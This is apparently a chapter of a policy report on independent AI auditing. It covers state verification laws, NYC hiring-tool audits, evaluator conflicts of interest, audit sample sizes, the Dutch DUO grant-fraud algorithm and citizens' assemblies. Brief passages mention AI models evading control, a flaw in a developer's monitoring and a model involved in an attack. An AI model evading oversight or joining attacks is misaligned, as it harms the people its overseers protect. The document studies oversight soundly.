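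The fund's administrator spends $2 million on running costs and keeps $2 million in reserve for disputed findings. It spends $8 million on four examinations of leading models at $2 million each, and another $8 million on twenty examinations of systems in use, such as hiring or welfare tools, at $400,000 each. The administrator chooses the examiner for each job by lot from the licensed IVOs with the right skills. Company A pays $12 million whether it passes or fails, and an examiner that fails it is as likely as before to get the next job, so q is zero as far as fees are concerned.

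Other pressures remain. Company A supplies 60% of the money, so the administrator has reason to worry about what A thinks. All four companies would like a smaller fund and can lobby for one together, which is a reason to fix the rate in law for several years. An examiner may also hope for a job at Company A, which a levy cannot prevent.

Illinois already has a small levy of this kind. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. The state could collect auditors' fees in the same way, but the Act leaves each developer to hire and pay its own auditor.

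### What the states passed in 2026

The official texts differ on nearly everything that affects an examiner's independence. The table draws on the Illinois Act, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) and the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026).

| Law | Must anyone undergo verification? | Risks that count | Who designates examiners | Start |
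|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Any risk from an AI system or model | Government Operations Agency | Agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Whatever that state law covers | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | No | Personal injury, property damage, privacy and other harms | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | 1 October 2027, ending 31 March 2031 |
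| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | Catastrophic risk | Nobody; the developer picks its auditor | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Personal injury and property damage | Nobody yet | A study only |

Illinois is the only one of the four states to make audits compulsory. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) highlight that California's and New York's laws on large developers do not require them. The Illinois law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve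 a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risk that covers ten required topics, and whether it follows that plan. It does not decide whether a model is safe. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says companies must confirm "compliance with their own standards". A developer that sets a lax threshold for danger and keeps to it could pass, although the auditor must also assess its internal controls in detail.

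Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, though it can insist that the auditor read documents on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy. It may redact only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as those reasons allow. This rule is stricter than the one in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, but the Act entitles even state officials only to a redacted copy.

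Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so someone who suspects an audit was a sham can complain but cannot use the Act to sue the developer.

California's SB 813 creates a title that examiners can earn but does not require developers to use them. Developers may still volunteer for an audit because it could help them in court. An early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model that injured someone, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption, and under the final text an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case.

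Connecticut struck a similar bargain. A company can use its verification as evidence in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, but only for the specific harm that the verification covered, and not if the company acted recklessly or misled the examiner. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general. If the reward were too generous, companies would look for the most lenient examiner. Connecticut runs some risk of this because each prospective examiner proposes which harms it will check and what level of risk is acceptable. Under the Act, examiners draft the standards and the state approves them, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the pilot's standards as set by the state.

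AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. Auditors may not examine their own work, and an auditing firm may not assign someone who held a responsible position in the audited area of the audited company during the previous year. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends. The auditor must list what it could not examine, but it gives its report to the company and does not have to publish it. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence.

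Virginia's legislature has commissioned a study of whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is worthwhile. The bill passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), an advocacy group for the IVO model. The legislature provided $25,000 and asked for the study by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That is a small budget for a study that is supposed to cover other states' practices and the cost of a framework, among other subjects.

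Two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license IVOs. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license them to audit leading models twice a year. It would also override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the few ways to penalize a careless examiner. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require twice-yearly assessments by IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses. Neither had become law when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in October. If either becomes law, Illinois would let developers comply with it instead of the state's own law, as long as the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent.

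### Whether verification leaves everyday harms out

Kalkar and colleagues argue that these schemes mostly address developers' questions about catastrophic risk. Hospitals, employers and schools that use AI need to know what it does in their own setting, and affected communities need to know how it changes the services they depend on. The paper warns that a field of examiners built around a few large developers could look independent while working on those developers' terms.

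The official texts support much of this. Illinois has the only state law that requires developers to undergo verification, and it covers only catastrophic risk. Both federal proposals also concentrate on catastrophe. Connecticut's pilot covers privacy and SB 813 covers any risk, so they could reach everyday harms, but neither requires developers or deployers to do anything.

None of the laws would have done much for Angela Lipps. Her wrongful arrest was far below the Illinois threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, so an auditor there would have had no reason to examine the software. In Connecticut or California, the maker of a face-recognition tool could volunteer for verification, but would be most likely to do so if it expected a good result.

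Affected people also have little part in designing the schemes. SB 813 requires the working groups that help set its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", so in terms of the four-part test, affected people have a voice only at the agency's discretion.

The Illinois law is better than its critics' proposal in one respect, because it gives the public a redacted copy of the auditor's report, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would release only a structured statement. The four critics also have a stake in the argument, since their affiliations include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, and organisations like these might gain from a wider market for evaluation. That doesn't make their criticism wrong, and anyone can check it against the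 laws.

One could reply that few people can examine a leading model for signs that it might help build a weapon or escape control, so they should begin with irreversible harms. Kalkar and colleagues accept that qualified evaluators are scarce, and they include severity and reversibility among their criteria for deciding what needs verification. People who suffer everyday harms also have other routes to redress, such as discrimination law for a rejected job applicant, whereas no court can undo an engineered pandemic.

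This is a good reason to assign the scarcest specialists to the most dangerous models, but a weaker reason to leave hiring and welfare systems out of the law, because checking those takes mostly different people. An auditor of a hiring tool needs statistics, employment law and some knowledge of recruitment. Goyal, Cen and Ho found that access to a model's internals adds little when measuring unequal treatment, so these auditors would seldom need to work inside a developer. The two kinds of work still compete for money and legislators' time. A few companies build leading models, but a very large number of organisations use AI. Examining all of them would be impossible, so Kalkar and colleagues would limit verification to high-risk uses.

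### What New York City's compulsory audits produced

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

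The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selected 40% of men and 30% of women (invented figures), the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. The law also leaves out age and disability.

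For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law does not cover its tool because a recruiter is involved. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

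The city did not find out either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors, reviewing the same companies, found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the right department.

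Few complaints are likely when applicants don't know that software rejected them. Employers also have a reason not to publish a poor impact ratio, since it could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. By contrast, the penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day counts as a separate violation.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. It will publish a list of the large developers that have registered with the state, so anyone can see whose audit is missing. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring tools. Illinois's fines are also larger. But Illinois shares one weakness with New York City's Local Law 144, because the audited party hires the auditor under both laws. A law on everyday harms would need a register of the systems it covers, or at least a regulator that searches for them.

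### Shared money and shared staff

An examiner that takes no fee from developers may still depend on people with a stake in those developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators in September, has twelve members. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has funded much work on AI risk. Some of the donors also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another evaluator, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. In November, OpenAI chose four organisations as assessors, including METR and Transluce.

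Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that funded the oil companies' inspectors. The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it does not show that any finding was biased, and Bak-Coleman does not identify a biased finding. Bak-Coleman relied heavily on AI to compile the map of connections behind the essay and acknowledges that the map is incomplete.

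The evaluators' own rules partly address the problem of independence. The Forum's conditions include disclosure of conflicts of interest and payment that doesn't depend on findings. Under its policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Evaluators have also published material unwelcome to developers, including METR's account of a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring and Apollo's complaint about access at OpenAI. This is evidence that evaluators aren't simply subservient to developers, though outsiders can't know what an evaluator chose not to pursue.

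Bak-Coleman expects defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. The point about sales has some force, because someone without shares gains nothing when the price rises. The point about charitable vehicles is weaker, because a foundation that holds AI shares has more to give away when they go up, and the evaluators it funds may benefit.

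Money is only one way for examiners to resemble each other or the people they examine. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander offer a way to calculate what such resemblance costs. Their subject is AI auditors built on the same model as the system they audit, but the arithmetic applies to any two examiners. If each misses a given fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

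p² + ρp(1 − p)

Take p as 20%. Two unrelated examiners both miss 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 they both miss 20%, so the second examiner adds nothing. For n examiners, the number of independent opinions is in effect

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, twelve organisations are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since the real figure for the Forum's members is unknown. But Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of AI judges in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

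The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had problems of both kinds. OpenAI gave the investigators free computing credits for their AI analysts, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Those analysts ran on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

Disclosure could settle the factual part of this dispute and let readers apply METR's test themselves. With each assessment, an evaluator could publish its main donors, the share of its budget each provides, and each donor's holdings in the examined company and its rivals, including holdings through charities. It could also list free computing and other in-kind support. For each team member, it could list past employers in the industry, any remaining shares, and any current job talks.

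Disclosing the ties does not show whether they distort findings. A funder could test this by paying two teams with different backers and backgrounds to examine the same system, and publishing both reports before either team had seen the other's. If the team from outside the usual circle kept finding faults that the other missed, the usual evaluators' shared backers and backgrounds would be a practical problem as well as a matter of appearances.

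## Testing systems from outside, with or without permission

Nobody needs a licence or a contract to test a system from outside. Some organisations give outside auditors records, but when an organisation refuses, auditors have to work with what any user can see. The practice is older than AI, and *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to studies of housing and job discrimination, which researchers often ran with the communities concerned. In a typical study, two people with matching finances but different skin colours would ask the same landlord about the same flat.

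### From a grievance to a finding

An outside audit often begins with people who believe a system has wronged them. They first have to turn the grievance into a question that evidence can answer. "The software is racist" is too vague, so they might instead ask, "Does the software reject Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes?" This question specifies the groups, the outcome and what has to be equal.

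The auditors then collect cases. They can ask lawyers and unions for files, invite people to donate their own records, or submit applications from invented people. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) considers donated records better evidence than simulated users for audits of online feeds, because they reflect what real people experienced. But people choose whether to donate, and those whose applications went smoothly have little reason to share their records.

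Auditors can miss harm if they make the wrong comparison. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than their need for care. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Auditors who only compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found nothing wrong. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

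Before publishing, auditors need to rule out chance and innocent explanations, and let the organisation correct factual errors. They should publish their method, the test dates and the version tested, because a fairness audit can become out of date when a supplier changes its language model, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) warns.

Finally, auditors have to press for change. Diakopoulos describes audits as a source of information that courts, regulators and citizens' groups must understand and use. It therefore helps auditors to decide at the start whom they want to persuade. A newspaper can print a suspicious pattern, but a judge will ask what it proves about the claimant's own case.

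### How many cases are enough

Suppose a tenants' union collects 200 decisions made by a landlord's screening software, 100 for each of two groups. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The software approved 70% of group A and 58% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.13

The union can therefore report a gap of 12 points, give or take 13. The true gap could be as large as 25 points, but the software might treat both groups alike, so the landlord could fairly say the audit proved nothing.

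With about 122 cases per group, the margin would shrink to just under 12 points. That is still too few to rely on. If the true gap is 12 points, roughly half of all samples will show a smaller one, and at this size those samples would be inconclusive. Auditors who want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap can work out the number of cases per group, n, from the two approval rates p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

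The 1.96 is for 95% confidence and the 0.84 is for the 80% chance of detection. If the software approves 70% of group A, the union would need about this many cases:

| Approval rate of group B | Gap | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 90 |
| 58% | 12 points | 250 |
| 62% | 8 points | 550 |
| 66% | 4 points | 2,130 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A small community group can realistically find a large injustice, but finding a small injustice that affects many people usually takes an organisation with thousands of records. Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiment suggests that auditors with enough cases can measure a gap like this without seeing inside the model.

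The formula accounts only for chance. It assumes that the cases are a random sample, so if a union heard mainly from rejected tenants, adding more such cases will not correct the bias. It also does not rule out other causes of a gap, such as lower average incomes in group B. Auditors who compare many groups also risk false alarms. If the software is entirely fair and they make 20 independent comparisons at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one apparent gap is about 64%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of comparisons.

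### What affected people notice

Auditors with a large sample can still ask the wrong question, and people who live with a system may know better what to ask. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu, where schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture. They give the example of ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. The answer mentioned an initial welcome, growing tensions and Cook's death. It left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of Hawaiʻi Island and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands.

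Every sentence of that answer could pass a test of factual accuracy. The educators wanted tools that would show whether a text reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts and would trace the genealogy of its sources. Such genealogy matters in Hawaiian culture, and ordinary source-finding tools do not provide it. The workshops produced designs for auditing tools rather than an audit, so they do not show how often ChatGPT makes such omissions. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the specific harms and designs may not apply elsewhere.

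Definitions can hide harm in the same way. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at an AI conference where 16 queer people examined four hypothetical cases: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the work of labelling hateful posts. In groups of four, they looked for harms at every stage from problem definition to evaluation. The group examining the image filter thought the most important question was who had defined "sexually explicit". If the people who labelled the training images considered drag performers explicit, a filter could match their labels perfectly and still remove the performers' pictures.

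Pranav and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The participants all had technical backgrounds in AI, and they had only 30 minutes for the analysis itself. The worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar answers. No conventional audit of the same systems was available for comparison, so the workshop cannot show that the participants found anything experts would have missed. Because the cases were hypothetical, no company could correct the participants either. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had a larger group of 110 people judge 13 government systems, but they too worked from scenarios.

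*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected evidence from real use through a browser extension of the same name. Users send in a ChatGPT conversation along with what they were trying to do, how it went and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable. The average satisfaction score was 4.19, yet the students reported that 23.1% of the tasks failed. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores could easily miss those failures, and standard benchmarks don't account for what a particular user wanted. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, probably in part because people keep typing when the first answer is no good.

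The margin of error on the failure rate would be about 6 percentage points if the 194 conversations were independent and randomly chosen. But they came from 25 students who chose what to report, so the true uncertainty is larger. Results from students at one American university are also a poor guide to how well ChatGPT serves other groups, such as people applying for benefits.

Users can miss things that experts would catch. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, ran three workshops in which 21 people, recruited around a university campus, examined a search engine built for the purpose. It ranked Wikipedia articles either by matching keywords or by using a neural network to judge meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the neural ranking put far more relevant results near the top. Participants described harms that standard measures of relevance leave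 out, and asked to see the whole search process and to have a means of recourse. But the researchers had also planted a manipulated ranking, and participants who had come to trust the neural version did not notice manipulations. If this holds more widely, user audits will become less reliable as systems become more convincing. It would be sensible for affected people to say what counts as harm and for technical auditors to look for tampering.

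### What stands in an outsider's way

Auditors who work without permission may have to open accounts under fake names or send thousands of automated queries, and companies often forbid both. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) concludes that an outside auditor has probably violated the service's terms. It distinguishes audits that check one definite rule from looser investigations that use made-up data to build an imitation of the algorithm. The first kind is better suited to a prosecution, but it is delicate because it uses real people's data. A university may have lawyers to weigh these risks, but a tenants' union probably doesn't.

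A safe harbour would reduce the risk to outside testers. In 2024 a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. In return, testers would follow published rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before describing it in public. Deciding who has acted in good faith is difficult. If the developer decides, it can refuse protection to its harshest critics, so a statute or an independent reviewer would protect outsiders better.

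Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. Software companies have long had channels for security bugs, but a security team may turn away a report that a hiring model marks down women, because that is not a security bug. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, channels that accept many kinds of flaw, and a way to pass reports on to every developer concerned, since the same weakness can appear in several companies' models. Participants in the queer workshop wanted a simpler way to report wrongly removed pictures and get a prompt reply.

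Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by giving vetted researchers a legal right to non-public data from very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must need the data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The Act separately requires yearly audits. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026), the methods used in these audits come from financial reporting and suit systems that change little.

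The procedure for requesting non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, so it has had little time to produce findings. Article 40 also covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Access to a platform's code may tell researchers less than they hope. X has voluntarily published much of the code that decides which posts people see, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined it. The code runs to about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it. They found 13 points where the working code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They could see, for example, that X lowers the rank of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but not by how much, because the company can override the value in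 the published code. The components that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection, and more of the process became hidden in 2025, when X built its language model, Grok, into it.

Article 40 does not explicitly include or exclude source code, so researchers who request it should also ask for the settings and models it depends on. But the article does not help anyone investigate a welfare agency or a police supplier such as Clearview, because neither is a very large online platform.

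### The Dutch student-grant case

Dutch students who live away from home get a larger grant than those who live with their parents, currently by €2,300 a year, and some students give a false address to get it. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, describes the four steps the education agency DUO used to find them from 2012 to 2023. First, an algorithm gave each student risk points for age, type of education and distance from their parents, and sorted students into six risk categories. DUO's staff then chose whom to investigate from the list. Next, a contractor visited the address or made enquiries in the neighbourhood. Finally, DUO decided whether to reclaim the grant, and could add a fine.

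The algorithm was a simple set of rules and did not use ethnicity. A student visited by an inspector could not know who else was being visited, but lawyers were better placed to see a pattern. According to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), journalists spoke to 32 lawyers who had worked on 376 cases. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that 97% of the students in the court cases had a migration background and that DUO lost a quarter of the cases. This was not a random sample, since some students would have paid without contesting the accusation, but it was striking enough that the minister immediately stopped the selection when the reports appeared in June 2023.

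The ministry then commissioned an investigation from the accounting firm PwC, and DUO commissioned another from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-governmental organisation. At first, neither investigator had data on students' migration background. PwC could say only that DUO had probably checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than their risk scores justified. On 1 March 2024 the minister apologised and concluded that the checks had discriminated indirectly, meaning that an apparently neutral practice had put one group at a particular disadvantage.

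Algorithm Audit then obtained better data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several Algorithm Audit staff, reports that DUO supplied non-public records from its algorithm and the national statistics office provided figures on students' origins. The office released group totals instead of individual records, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any student's background.

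The algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff then picked them for a home visit six times as often. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) adds that they received more visits even when their risk score was low. The auditors found no sign that individual officials discriminated deliberately. One possible cause was an instruction not to visit student houses, which would shift visits towards other groups if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live there.

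Few auditors can count on a statistics office for data on origin, so Holstege and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need it. The method starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits whichever group varies most in how often the algorithm labels its members high-risk. It then checks on a separate set of students whether the most unusual group differs from everyone else, using the Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms. The group with the highest bias contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more people aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This was consistent with the known disadvantage of students with a non-European background. But the researchers already knew what they should find. An auditor without that knowledge would still have to work out whom the group represented, so the researchers call the tool a starting point for human judgement.

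The money followed a ruling on 29 October 2024, when a court in the province of Overijssel annulled one of DUO's decisions because the agency had obtained its only evidence through discriminatory selection. About 80 similar cases were pending. Two weeks later the minister, Eppo Bruins, promised to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the selection since 2012. The same day, the Dutch data protection authority published a finding that DUO had broken privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

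Bruins's letter shows that about €47 million in compensation was to go to 10,000 students, an average of about €4,700 each. The €61 million often given in news reports includes administration costs. In April 2026 the government accepted liability for further harm, such as mental health problems, and announced a second scheme in the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026).

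| | Repayment | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2024 | April 2026 |
| Students who had to pay (about 10,000) | Fines and reclaimed grants returned | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Students visited without penalty (about 12,000) | Nothing to return | €500 |
| Expected cost | €61 million | €80 million |
| Of which administration | €14 million | About half |
| Planned completion | 2028 | 2030 |

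Together the schemes should cost about €141 million, including some €54 million for administration. Several dozen students received the first €200,000 in February 2025, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025), and the main repayments began that September. Up to 4,000 people whom inspectors visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 can also claim damages, but they must come forward themselves because DUO's records on them are incomplete.

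Some of the money will go to students who did cheat. The government accepts this because it can't use the evidence it has against them and can no longer collect new evidence. In parliament, Boomsma (2026) objected to the planned €2,000 payments in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*. Some students asked whether DUO could be objective, since it will assess the claims itself. In response, the government set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

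### Whether the audits made the difference

Many audits achieve much less than this. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that New York City's bias audits left remedy to other mechanisms, and cites a study that found Canada's federal AI register makes systems visible but gives people no way to contest them. A weak audit can even do harm by making a faulty system look trustworthy, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes as "audit washing". Even a critical audit achieves little if nobody publishes it, as happened with the Eticas Foundation's child-welfare audit.

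The Dutch case partly supports the sceptics. The minister stopped the selection because of news reports, before PwC or Algorithm Audit had found anything. The apology came before the auditors had figures on migration background. The ministry and DUO had also failed to act on earlier warnings, so information alone had not been enough. Amnesty International's *Netherlands*, a 2024 briefing on the same system, added to the outside pressure, making it even harder to credit any one report with the result.

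But the audits showed how well DUO's risk factors predicted abuse, which the journalists could not do. European law permits a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO could have argued that its risk factors caught cheats, and its checks on random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 made it possible to test that defence. Age and level of education were poor predictors of abuse. Distance from parents had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and for students in higher education. The later finding about home visits also mattered, because Bruins gave the faulty manual selection as one of the reasons for reversing the decisions.

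Several other conditions were in place:

- DUO had kept records good enough to identify most of the people it had penalised and what it had taken from them.
- Judges could exclude evidence that came from discrimination, and without that evidence the penalties had no basis.
- One minister had the authority to reverse all the decisions at once, including those that students had never appealed.
- The government had money available, left over from its budget for reintroducing the basic grant.

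An audit of a private hiring tool will rarely have all of these. The employer may not have kept applicants' scores, and nobody can give a rejected applicant a job that someone else now holds. The Dutch case is well known because it ended in repayment, so it cannot show how often audits succeed. But it suggests that auditors should find out early who can reverse a decision and what proof that person would need.

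The students did better on consequence than on voice under the four-part test. The ministry invited about 5,000 of them to talk about the home visits, and the 83 who took part did so after the apology. Inspectors now announce visits in advance, and DUO asks for feedback afterwards.

Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for checks at random. In June 2026, according to Cursor's *State Commission*, a state commission advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling altogether and named DUO as an example of what can go wrong. That month the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reported that DUO was working on a new risk model but still lacked enough reliable data to validate it. The ministry has promised that independent experts will help test the model and that its legality will be checked periodically once it is in use.

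## Running public deliberation that developers act on

The Dutch education ministry asked students about DUO's home visits only after the minister had apologised for them. A mini-public, such as a citizens' assembly or citizens' jury, is one way to ask people earlier. A stratified lottery picks its members, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other companies have borrowed parts of this method to find out how the public thinks AI should behave, but none has let the public decide.

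### From a question to a formal answer

Snohomish County, in Washington state, held a mini-public on how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and put in more than 1,000 hours in total. They considered bias, accuracy, the environmental footprint of data centres, and how AI might make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

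The first step in running a mini-public is to write its remit, the question its members have to decide. The commissioning body usually does this, and it can leave out whatever it doesn't want to discuss. Members can say no if the question is "Should the county use AI to screen benefit claims?", but not if it is "How can the county make its AI screening fairer?"

After the lottery, members read briefing papers and question experts. Whoever chooses the experts can steer the result, so organisers often ask people with different views to check the material. For a forum on AI agents in November 2025, academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing papers, and some also answered participants' questions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Members then talk in small groups, where a facilitator draws out quiet people and stops confident ones from taking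 over. Finally, they draft and vote on recommendations.

Once an assembly has made its recommendations, the decision-maker has to reply. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, written for institutions that want to run an assembly, treats what happens afterwards as a separate stage. A good reply comes by a date fixed in advance, addresses each recommendation, and gives reasons for each refusal. Without such a reply, members can't tell whether anyone used their advice.

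### What a lottery corrects and what it misses

Suppose a city wants a panel of 50 people to advise on its use of AI. It invites 20,000 residents picked at random, and 600 of them (3%) volunteer. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Graduates and people with strong views about AI volunteer more often than others.

| Group | Share of residents | Invitations | Reply rate | Volunteers | Seats out of 50 |
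|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 8,000 | 4.5% | 360 | 20, by quota |
| No degree | 60% | 12,000 | 2% | 240 | 30, by quota |
| Strong views on AI | 20% | 4,000 | 9% | 360 | About 30, by chance |
| No strong views | 80% | 16,000 | 1.5% | 240 | About 20, by chance |

A second draw, among the volunteers, corrects the overrepresentation of graduates. The city fills 20 seats from the 360 graduates and 30 from the 240 volunteers without a degree, so a graduate has a 5.6% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has 12.5%. In practice, organisers set quotas for several characteristics at once, such as age, sex and district.

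Nothing corrects the balance of opinion, because the city set no quota for it. If strong views are equally common among volunteers with and without degrees, about 30 members of the panel will hold them, compared with 10 in a true cross-section of the city. Let s be the share of residents with some trait, r₁ their reply rate and r₀ everyone else's. The trait's share among the volunteers is then

s × r₁ ÷ [s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀]

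In the example, this is 0.018 ÷ 0.030, or 60%. The city could ask about views of AI on the reply form and add a quota if a reliable survey had measured those views among residents. It could also pay members and cover childcare, which would encourage replies from people who otherwise couldn't take the time. But some residents distrust official letters and will never volunteer, so the city can't use a quota to select them.

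Deliberation exercises run by AI companies have had more basic problems. In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz mentions digital-only formats, narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. Excluding them is convenient when participants have to comment on a chatbot, but many people affected by AI have never used one.

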